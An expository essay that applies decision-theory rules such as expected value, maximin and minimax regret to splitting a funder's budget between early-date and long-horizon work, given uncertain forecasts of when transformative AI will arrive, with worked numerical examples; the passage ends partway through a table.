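# Minimax regret, robust decision making and other rules for dividing resources when the arrival date of transformative AI is unknown

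## The choice between early and late AI, and the rules for making it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but a foundation or government department with a fixed budget may have to act on some view of the date, because the date affects what its projects are worth. Lobbying for a safety law that could pass next year is most valuable if transformative AI is close. A new research field may take decades to yield much, and could become pointless if transformative AI arrives first.

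In its simplest form, the problem has two possible dates for transformative AI, an early one around 2030 and a late one around 2070. Early-date work is useful mainly if transformative AI arrives soon, while long-horizon work needs many years without a transformation to produce its benefits. The funder must divide the money between them before learning which date is correct, and the available probability estimates may be badly wrong. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has no agreed answer for such a case. It has a number of rules, several dating from around 1950, which often give different answers.

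### Why funders face the question now

Part of the reason is that charities may soon receive much more money. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI plan to list their shares on the stock market, and observers expect tens of billions of dollars to reach charities as a result, according to IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026), an article in a health-policy newsletter. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Many of the future donors favour effective altruism, a movement that directs money to the uses with the strongest evidence and the highest return. Donors who follow this approach compare projects by their expected benefits, and to estimate the benefits of a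 twenty-year project they have to assume something about what will happen during those years.

Large funders do not always make that assumption explicit. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that works with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, has committed $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028 to programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends, and it is speeding up its giving. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives two reasons for this, neither of which depends on when transformative AI arrives. More donors will soon support similar programmes, so saving a life costs less now than it will then, and charities need time to hire and expand before they can absorb larger sums.

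*Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*, a post by a grantmaker who works on alternative proteins, objects to this kind of silence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) The post recalls that donors in global health and climate mostly failed to prepare for a second Trump presidency, although the chance of one was about 50%, and then watched the American aid agency USAID disappear. It argues from expected value that, given a serious chance of transformative AI within five years, some preparations are almost certainly worth making. A reader who commented on the post liked a different part of it, the search for projects that stay valuable whether AI comes early or late. That criterion can favour different projects than expected value does.

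*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* addresses donors who care mainly about the near future. It divides their options into "fast" interventions, which have an immediate effect and little afterwards, and interventions that produce value over a long time. Taking AGI timelines into account shifts some money towards the fast ones. It may also give donors a reason to prepare to spend everything quickly if there is warning that AGI is coming.

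Governments have the same problem but less freedom to specialise. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning when AI's arrival date is unknown, describes two common policy mistakes. One is to treat expert disagreement as permission to believe whichever date is convenient, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also think it might not. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably will not happen until the events are under way and only hurried, blunt responses remain. The essay argues that governments, universities and civil society should do more to hedge against an early date. It suggests that people who already work on AI risk may make the opposite mistake, neglecting work that takes five years or more to produce results.

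Advice to funders therefore varies a great deal. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps as soon as early 2028 if nobody slows development, and urges most people without technical training to choose work that can succeed within six to twelve months. Forethought lists a doctorate, a book, a new organisation and a new academic field as examples of worthwhile slow work. A funder that gave all its money to either kind of work would be betting on when transformative AI will arrive.

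### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but does know the odds. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight proposed using "risk" for cases like this, where the probabilities can be measured, and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook turned the distinction into a scale that decision theorists still use. Under certainty, each action has one known outcome. Under risk, it has several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or not even meaningful.

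Most real choices fall between the last two. Someone who leaves home without seeing a forecast still knows that the chance of rain is above 1% and below 99%. Later writers have therefore divided uncertainty further. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a scheme by Walker and colleagues that starts with statistical uncertainty, which roughly matches Luce and Raiffa's "risk". The next level is scenario uncertainty, where people can describe the possible outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to assign probabilities to them. It is followed by recognised ignorance, where even the basis for writing scenarios is weak, and finally by the things people do not know that they do not know. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no exact figure.

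Deep uncertainty is the usual name for the lower part of this scale, where no single probability distribution over the possibilities is well supported or agreed. The arrival of transformative AI fits that description, although it is an unusual case because forecasters publish whole probability curves for it. These curves differ widely and are hard to check. A weather service can count how often it rained on the days to which it gave a 70% chance of rain. This tests calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, but an event that happens at most once provides very little evidence of it. A funder's knowledge therefore falls between complete ignorance and risk, and the funder can reasonably consult rules designed for either.

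### The classical rules

The older rules all start from a table. The rows are the options, the columns are the possible states of the world, and each cell holds the payoff u(a, s) of option a in state s. Suppose someone going out for the day can take an umbrella, a thin raincoat or neither, and scores each result for comfort on an invented scale.

| Option | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if dry | Worst payoff | Plain average | Regret if it rains | Regret if dry | Largest regret |
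|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Raincoat | 4 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

**Expected value** is the average of an option's payoffs, weighted by the probability p(s) of each state:

EV(a) = p(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + p(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + …

The rule is to choose the option with the highest figure. If the chance of rain is 70%, the umbrella scores 6, the raincoat 5.5 and taking neither 4.2. At 30% the order reverses, and taking neither scores 9.8, the raincoat 7.5 and the umbrella 6. So a person who trusts a forecast of 70% when the true chance is 30% takes the umbrella and loses 3.8 points on average. The usual defence of the rule, that good and bad luck even out over many similar decisions, is weaker for a choice made only once.

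**Maximin** dispenses with probabilities. It picks the option whose worst payoff is best:

choose a to maximise min over s of u(a, s)

John von Neumann first proposed maximin for games against an intelligent opponent. The statistician Abraham Wald extended it to "games against nature", in which the outcome depends on the weather or another impersonal factor rather than an opponent. In the example, maximin selects the umbrella, with its guaranteed 6 points, and would do so even if a dry day without one were worth 1,400.

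**The Hurwicz rule** softens this pessimism by looking at the best payoff too. Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, put it forward in 1951 in a series of short notes for the Cowles Commission, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The decision maker picks a number α between 0 and 1 as a degree of optimism and gives each option the score

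H(a) = α × (best payoff of a) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff of a)

When α is 0, this rule is the same as maximin, and when α is 1, only the best case counts. (Some textbooks apply α to the worst payoff instead, which reverses the scale.) The umbrella scores highest when α is below 0.4, the raincoat when α is between 0.4 and about 0.44, and going without when α is above that. The value of α reflects the chooser's temperament, not the evidence about rain.

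**The equal-probability rule**, which usually carries the name of Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats ignorance as a reason to give every state the same weight. With n states, the score of an option is its plain average:

L(a) = (1/n) × (sum of u(a, s) over all states)

Here the option "neither" wins, with a score of 7. The calculation is the same as for expected value, but the probabilities come from how someone has divided up the states. If the person lists drizzle, downpour and dry weather instead of rain and dry weather, the probability of dry weather falls from a half to a third without any new information about the weather.

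**Minimax regret** is the rule that Leonard Savage introduced in 1951. Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given state and what the best available option would have yielded there:

r(a, s) = (highest payoff any option has in s) − u(a, s)

The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible payoff in the same weather. In rain the best payoff is 6, so the person with no protection, who gets 0, has a regret of 6. On a dry day the best is 14, and the person with the umbrella has a regret of 8. The raincoat is never more than 5 below the best, so the rule picks it, although it is not the best choice in either kind of weather. Regret depends on which options are in the table, because each is compared with the best of them.

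Maximin and minimax regret both suit a cautious person, but maximin guards against a bad result, while minimax regret guards against falling far behind what was possible. Minimax regret therefore counts a missed opportunity on a dry day as a loss, just as it does a soaking on a wet day. It matches the concern of a funder who fears both wasting the chance that a late date would give and being unprepared for an early one.

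Without any forecast, the same table leads to the umbrella under maximin, the raincoat under minimax regret and neither under equal weights. Arithmetic cannot settle which rule is right. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the American research organisation RAND, compared such rules more generally by studying the axioms, or basic conditions, that a rule for choosing might have to satisfy.

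### Three later methods

More recent methods try to use partial knowledge of the probabilities without pretending that it is complete.

Robust decision making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, tests plans across many simulated futures to find those that do acceptably in most of them. It adds many more states to the classical decision table and searches for the conditions under which each plan fails.

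Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and a result the decision maker requires, and measures how wrong the estimate can be before an option falls short of that result. It is useful to a funder who has a forecast but distrusts it, because the funder does not have to estimate how likely an error of a given size is.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all taken to be compatible with the evidence. It replaces the single distribution used in ordinary expected value calculations. Each option then has a range of expected values, and if no option is best under every distribution, the funder needs a further rule to choose.

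RDM and info-gap analysis also differ from the classical rules in purpose. Mogensen and Thorstad describe them as mainly procedures for framing and exploring a decision, and say that their proponents sometimes hesitate to recommend an option.

### What two dates leave out

Forecasts spread the arrival of transformative AI over a century or more. This section considers only two dates, one early and one late, which leaves the probability of the early one as the single unknown. A reader can then work out on paper what each rule recommends and where their recommendations differ. This simplification causes some distortion, which differs between rules.

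The most obvious problem with using only two dates is that it leaves out the years between them. The forecast in Forethought's essay has a median of 2038, and its central 80% runs from 3 years ahead to 100, so a good deal of its probability lies close to neither 2030 nor 2070. Someone who wants a single probability of an early date must decide whether 2045 counts as early or late, and that decision changes the expected values. The equal-probability rule is affected more, because two dates give the early one a weight of a half, and adding a third date in 2050 cuts it to a third. Minimax regret may be unaffected. If the payoff of every option rises or falls in a straight line as the date moves from 2030 to 2070, the largest regret always occurs at one end of the range, so including the years between changes nothing. But payoffs need not follow a straight line. A training programme that needs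 ten years might be of little use in 2030, extremely valuable in 2045 and redundant by 2070, because others would have done the same work by then. With only the two end dates in the table, such a programme looks poor under every rule.

Forethought argues that by 2035 other companies may lead the field, the core technology may have changed and public opinion on regulation may have shifted a lot. Work for a late date therefore has to succeed in a world whose politics and industry nobody can describe yet, and a single payoff figure for 2070 has to summarize many such worlds. Real funders can also revise their decision, moving whatever money they have left if the transformation has not happened by 2035.

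Transformative AI may also arrive gradually rather than on a single date. *Broad Timelines* compares the approach of AGI to hikers climbing into a cloud. The cloud has a clear edge when seen from the valley, but the haze thickens gradually as the hikers climb, so they cannot agree on when they entered it, though they all later agree that they are above it. If AI transforms the economy over fifteen years, some long-horizon work will produce results partway through and achieve part of its full value.

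Finally, people disagree about what counts as arrival. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that existing systems were already AGI, and Forethought, which uses a stricter standard, concedes that the point is debatable. Forethought calls AI transformative when it brings a dramatic change in the world, such as AI able to take over from humanity if its goals were bad, permanent unemployment for half of all people, or a doubled rate of technological progress. Other forecasters ask when AI could do any remote job, or when it could match the best human experts at nearly every mental task. These events could come years apart, so a forecaster who gives 2030 and another who gives 2045 may expect the same future.

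## How far AI forecasts can be trusted

The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. On 10 November 2026, less than three months after its previous update, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

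Most of the change came from one estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR put Anthropic's current pace of AI progress at roughly double its past rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

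In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when AI would replace a company's software engineers in three ways, based on the length of the tasks AI can finish, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three dates were close together, which gave the group some encouragement. But this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because all three estimates fed into one model, with inputs that the same few people had guessed.

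Other observers moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical that AI will rapidly improve itself.

The group's earlier revisions went in both directions. In May 2025 an update to one of the models behind *AI 2027* moved its median date for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029, and the upper end of its 80% range from 2039 to 2052, according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone, the automated coder, had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A funder who redivided the budget after each revision would have shifted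 money towards long-horizon work and then back within a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the forecasters' final views rest only partly on the modelling and partly on intuition.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey of the field is older than these forecasts. Katja Grace and colleagues published its results in a journal in 2025, but the 2,778 AI researchers who took part answered it in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The respondents had published at six leading venues. The 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two venues, and AI Impacts kept most of the questions identical so the results could be compared.

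In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's answer, although only fourteen months separated the two. The median in the first survey of the series, from 2016, was 2061, as *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) notes, so it had moved by only about one year between 2016 and 2022. An older survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found a median between 2040 and 2050 for a similar milestone, so researchers' expectations first moved later and then came back to about the same range.

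The same survey asked about the full automation of labour, and the median was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), attributes the difference to deployment, since automating all labour takes economic change as well as capable machines. That may be part of the explanation, but a job is a bundle of tasks, and it is hard to see why machines that outperform people at every task would need another 69 years to take over every job. A simpler explanation is that many respondents had no settled view and pictured different things when asked about jobs than when asked about tasks.

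Sarma and colleagues report that even different framings of the same definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The analysis also affects the result. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts then fitted a curve through each set and combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. A median of 2047 is therefore less precise than it looks, and it does not show the spread of opinion. VentureBeat reported that the same respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within about three years.

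In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

### The crowd and the individual forecasters

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and revise them as news comes in, shows the opposite pattern. Over about five years, its average forecast for AGI fell from roughly 50 years away to roughly five. If the first forecast had been right, the wait would have shortened by only about five years. Most of the fall came early. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the forecast date had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. It had slipped to 2033 by June 2025 and was August 2032 in the spring of 2026. To count as AGI on Metaculus,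 a system must withstand expert attempts to expose it as a machine in conversation and must also have robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions.

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so a large revision is not a fault in itself. But if they can predict the direction of their next revision, they should make it now. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that the crowd was reacting too slowly, though it could also mean that AI kept producing real surprises.

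Individual forecasters sometimes publish whole probability curves, which are more useful to a funder than a single year. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote the essay on broad timelines for Forethought, collects several of them:

- In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.
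- Ord's own forecast for transformative AI, from March 2026, has its median in 2038 and is broader than Kokotajlo's.
- Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

The curves overlap more than the medians suggest. Kokotajlo's peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then, because the curve has a long right tail. By his figures, the chance is 28% for the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later still. Ord comments that a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a fair summary of his own view too. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's curve has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

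Definitions account for part of the remaining disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues found that they do not account for all of it. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates, which suggests that the data do not settle the matter.

### Why a good record may not carry over

The usual way to choose between forecasters is to compare their past results. Todd (2026) did this for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, drawing partly on LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and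 they did so only slightly.

Some of the misses were large. Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies' total passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

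So even on questions about the next year or two, skill in geopolitics did not carry over well to AI. Carrying it over to the arrival of transformative AI is harder still, because the outcome of a single event says so little about the forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives an early date a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.6, and a funder initially thinks each equally likely to be right. If AI does arrive early, the funder's confidence in the second forecaster should rise to

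0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

If AI does not arrive early, confidence in the first should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. Neither result is close to conclusive, and both come too late to help with the budget.

Suppose the same two people had forecast 50 short questions, the first always saying 0.2 and the second 0.6, and 30 of the events had happened. The odds in favour of the second forecaster would be 3³⁰ / 2²⁰, or about 200 million to one. This is why short questions are attractive as a test. But the calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI mostly are not. A single unexpected acceleration made forecasts of mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue all too low, so Todd's many comparisons may amount to only a few separate tests.

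The short questions also leave out some of what the funder needs to know. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effect of AI on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The same people could therefore expect AI's abilities to improve much too slowly and still be right about how little it has changed the economy. Transformative AI is defined partly by economic and technological change, so a record of predicting test scores covers only part of the question. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.

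Government action makes forecasts even harder to check. According to the August update from AI Futures Project, the group's forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments impose a pause in 2027, nobody will learn whether the forecast for a world without a pause was accurate.

### The case for trusting the trends

The forecasts still have some value. Sarma and colleagues argue that some of the inputs are informative. The growth of computing power follows from the economics of hardware, investors in AI stand to lose money if they are wrong, and models have so far improved in a fairly regular way as developers train them with more computing power.

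*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that progress at work tasks is similarly regular. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an official American list of occupations. On tasks that take a person around an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was broad and continuous, with few sudden jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks, which makes it much easier to project than a series of isolated breakthroughs. If it continues, the best models will reach success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. However, the standard for success is only "minimally sufficient quality", and the tasks leave out all physical work.

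People who projected the trends have also done well recently. In August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario that had seemed extreme to many readers. Todd blames some of his errors on placing his forecasts halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it. His forecasts improved after he corrected this at the end of 2025.

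Forecasting from a trend still requires someone to choose an end point. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues projected the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways. A projection based on AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and one based on how much AI staff say the tools speed up their work gave the middle of 2028. The group's full model, filtered to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. This spread of about a year and a half hardly matters to a funder whose two dates are forty years apart. The larger doubt is whether an automated researcher would soon lead to a transformed world or only to much better software, and trends in research speed provide no direct evidence on that question. The trends are good evidence against ignoring an early date, but they do not establish how probable it is.

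### From forecasts to a probability

To use these forecasts in a budget that plans for an early and a late arrival date, a funder has to convert each one into a probability that AI arrives early. That probability depends on the cutoff for "early". One workable cutoff is the early 2030s, since most work meant for an early arrival would have had its effect by then.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Probability of an early date |
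|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers, AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | About 0.16 by 2030 |
| Ord, Forethought | March 2026 | Doubled rate of progress, and able to take over | About 0.2 by early 2031 |
| Crowd average, Metaculus | Spring 2026 | General AI, including robotic skills | 0.5 by August 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought's essay | Early 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 0.63 by January 2033 |
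| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Can automate all white-collar work | 0.35 to 0.65 before 2028 |

The survey figure is very rough because it assumes a straight line between the survey's 10% chance by 2027 and its 50% chance by 2047. Kokotajlo's figure is the sum of his figures for the current presidential term and the next. Erdil's median shows only that he puts the probability of arrival by any date before 2045 below 0.5.

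Most of these numbers fall between about 0.2 and 0.6. The worked examples from here on use that range and a best guess of 0.5, both as illustrations. Ord's and Kokotajlo's figures average about 0.4, and the evidence of late 2026 is a reason to go somewhat higher. In a problem with only two dates, the equal-probability rule also gives each date a weight of 0.5, regardless of the forecasts, so at this best guess it always agrees with expected value.

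The newest forecasts suggest that the top of the range, 0.6, may be too low. The highest figure from Lifland and colleagues is above 0.6 for a date before 2028, and it can only rise as the window extends into the 2030s. However, a lower figure could still be right, because the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown and concerns what AI can do, which may come before AI transforms the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of early transformative AI is 0.8 without a slowdown, and that there is a one in four chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past the early 2030s. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A funder who thinks a slowdown unlikely should use a higher top figure, perhaps 0.8. Someone who takes the survey's answer about the full automation of labour literally should use a bottom figure well below 0.2.

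The cut-off between early and late matters as much as the choice of forecaster. If "early" ends in the early 2030s, an arrival in 2038 counts as late, although it is much closer to 2030 than to 2070. Moving the cut-off to 2050, halfway between those dates, would raise Ord's probability of an early arrival from about 0.2 to more than 0.5, and Kokotajlo's to nearly 0.9. Whether 2050 is the better cut-off depends on the work being funded. A lobbying campaign that must succeed by 2030 gains nothing if AI arrives as late as 2045, whereas a research field founded today could have fifteen useful years by then.

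## A two-date budget under expected value and minimax regret

Suppose a funder can divide one budget between early-date work and long-horizon work. Spending it all on early-date work is worth 10 if transformative AI arrives early, around 2030, and 2 if it arrives late, around 2070. Spending it all on long-horizon work is worth 1 in the early case and 8 in the late one. These payoffs are made up to show how the rules work. The unit can be anything the funder values, provided it means the same thing at both dates.

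The funder in this two-date example can also divide the budget. Let x be the share that goes to early-date work, and assume for now that results are proportional to money, so that half the budget buys half the result. The payoffs are then

early: 10x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 9x

late: 2x + 8(1 − x) = 8 − 6x

The best possible payoff is 10 if AI is early and 8 if it is late. Subtracting the actual payoffs from these gives the regrets:

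early: 10 − (1 + 9x) = 9(1 − x)

late: 8 − (8 − 6x) = 6x

| Budget | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All early-date work | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 60% early-date work | 6.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 7/15 (about 47%) early-date work | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| All long-horizon work | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

### Where each rule puts the money

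If p is the probability of an early date, the expected value of a split is

EV(x) = p(1 + 9x) + (1 − p)(8 − 6x) = 8 − 7p + (15p − 6)x

The share x appears only in the last term, so each extra pound for early-date work raises the expected value when 15p − 6 is positive and lowers it when 15p − 6 is negative. The whole budget should therefore go to early-date work if p is above the break-even probability of 0.4, and to long-horizon work if p is below it. The forecasts in the previous section range from about 0.2 to 0.6, so two funders who trust different forecasters could spend everything on opposite kinds of work. The choice matters less near the break-even point. At p = 0.41, the two extreme budgets differ by only 0.15 in expected value.

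Minimax regret does not use p. As x rises, the regret from an early date falls and the regret from a late date grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting 9(1 − x) = 6x gives x = 0.6, so the funder spends 60% on early-date work and ends up 3.6 short of the best possible result whichever date is correct.

Maximin equalises the payoffs instead of the regrets. Setting 1 + 9x = 8 − 6x gives x = 7/15 and a payoff of 5.2 at either date, which is the most any split can guarantee.

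The economist Charles Manski has worked on splits of this kind for many years, mostly with medical treatments in mind. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives a general formula for two options. Let A be the advantage of early-date work if AI is early, here 10 − 1 = 9, and let B be the advantage of long-horizon work if AI is late, here 8 − 2 = 6. Then

minimax-regret share of early-date work = A / (A + B) = 9/15 = 0.6

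largest regret = AB / (A + B) = 54/15 = 3.6

The options have equal expected value when pA = (1 − p)B, so the break-even probability is p = B / (A + B) = 0.4. With proportional payoffs, the minimax-regret share always equals one minus this probability. Minimax regret therefore gives early-date work a large share if that work would be worth funding even at a low probability of an early date. The 60% share is calculated only from the payoffs, so it contains no information about when AI will arrive.

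### Why minimax regret splits the budget

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, explains the appeal of splitting with an invented disease called x-pox. Everyone in a community catches it, and everyone who goes untreated dies. One of two treatments works, but doctors do not know which, and giving a patient both is fatal. A health agency that gives everybody the same treatment saves the whole community or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. Manski thinks a reasonable agency could choose either policy. Splitting the treatments guarantees some mistakes but limits how bad they can be. Similarly, a funder with 60% in early-date work will have some money in the wrong place whichever date is correct.

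The argument becomes stronger if the disease comes in two waves. Splitting the first wave reveals which treatment works, and the agency can then save everyone in the second. Manski turns this into a procedure that recalculates the minimax-regret split each year. His example is a school district whose pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average. A new preparatory programme might yield anything from 0 to 4 years. The programme's best case beats the current result by 1.3 years and its worst case falls short by 2.7, so its initial share of pupils is

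(4 − 2.7) / (4 − 0) = 0.325

As results come in over four years, the range of possible outcomes narrows, and the share rises to 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and finally 1.

The AI funder gets little of this second benefit. Paying for both kinds of work may reveal which grantees are competent, but it reveals almost nothing about when transformative AI will arrive. The useful evidence on timing comes from the passage of time and from progress in AI, and a funder can watch both without splitting the budget. The yearly recalculation still applies. A funder who spends the budget gradually could move all the remaining money to long-horizon work if the early 2030s passed without a transformation.

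Maximin also splits the budget in the two-date example, but in many other problems it does not. Manski shows that it puts everything on one option whenever both options can have their worst results in the same state of the world. Here the worst results fall in different states, since early-date work does worst with a late date and long-horizon work does worst with an early one. Suppose the funder adds a third possibility, a financial crash that reduces the payoff of early-date work to 2 and that of long-horizon work to 1. Maximin then puts the entire budget into early-date work, because that gives the highest payoff in a crash. Minimax regret stays at 60%, because the choice of budget changes the payoff in a crash by at most 1.

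Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, say one of the main attractions of minimax regret is that it gives weight to the futures in which the decision matters, and does not let a disaster that hurts every option equally determine the choice. They also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin (applied to costs) and 0.329 under minimax regret. This advantage is small and comes from problems with no particular structure, so it is only weak evidence about any real budget.

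### The price of a wrong forecast

The funder's best guess is that the probability of an early date is 0.5. This is above the break-even probability, so the funder maximizes expected value by spending the whole budget on early-date work. The table shows what each budget yields on average if the right probability is different.

| Right probability of an early date | All early-date work | 60% early-date work | All long-horizon work |
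|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

If the correct probability of the early date is 0.2, a funder who spent everything on early-date work gets 3.6 on average instead of the 6.6 available, a loss of 3.0. The 60% split loses 1.8. A funder who trusts a forecast of 0.2 and spends everything on long-horizon work also loses 3.0 if the correct probability is 0.6, while the split loses 1.2. If the best guess of 0.5 is correct, the split loses 0.6 compared with spending everything on early-date work.

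The split therefore resembles insurance, in that it gives up 0.6 if the probability of an early date is 0.5 and gains 1.2 if it is 0.2. But a funder who can say how likely the forecast is to be wrong should not choose it. Suppose there is a chance q that the right probability is 0.2, and otherwise it is 0.5. The split beats spending everything on early-date work when 1.2q is greater than 0.6(1 − q), or when q is above a third. But the overall probability of an early date is then below 0.4, and spending everything on long-horizon work is better still. If q is a half, for example, the overall probability is 0.35, and the average payoffs are 4.8 for all early-date work, 5.1 for the split and 5.55 for all long-horizon work.

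The same is true of any doubt that the funder can express as a probability. It changes p, but with proportional payoffs, expected value still favours putting the whole budget on one date. Manski proves more generally that someone who maximises expected value never needs a mixture of options. The argument for the 60% split therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as doubts about the forecast that no probability captures, or a wish to avoid a large shortfall for its own sake, perhaps because a foundation that bet everything on the wrong date might lose the trust of its board.

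### When returns diminish

Proportional payoffs are often unrealistic. The first grants in a field usually go to the best people and projects, and later money has to go to weaker ones. One simple way to represent this is to replace the shares with their square roots:

early: 1 + 9√x

late: 2 + 6√(1 − x)

Spending the whole budget on early-date work still yields 10 if transformative AI arrives early and 2 if it arrives late. Spending it all on long-horizon work still yields 1 and 8. But the first half of the budget now produces about 70% of the gain from the whole budget.

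Expected value now recommends a split as well. At the best division, the last pound spent on each side must add the same amount to the average, because otherwise moving a pound across would improve it. This condition gives

x = (9p)² / [(9p)² + (6(1 − p))²]

| Rule | Early-date share, proportional payoffs | Early-date share, diminishing returns |
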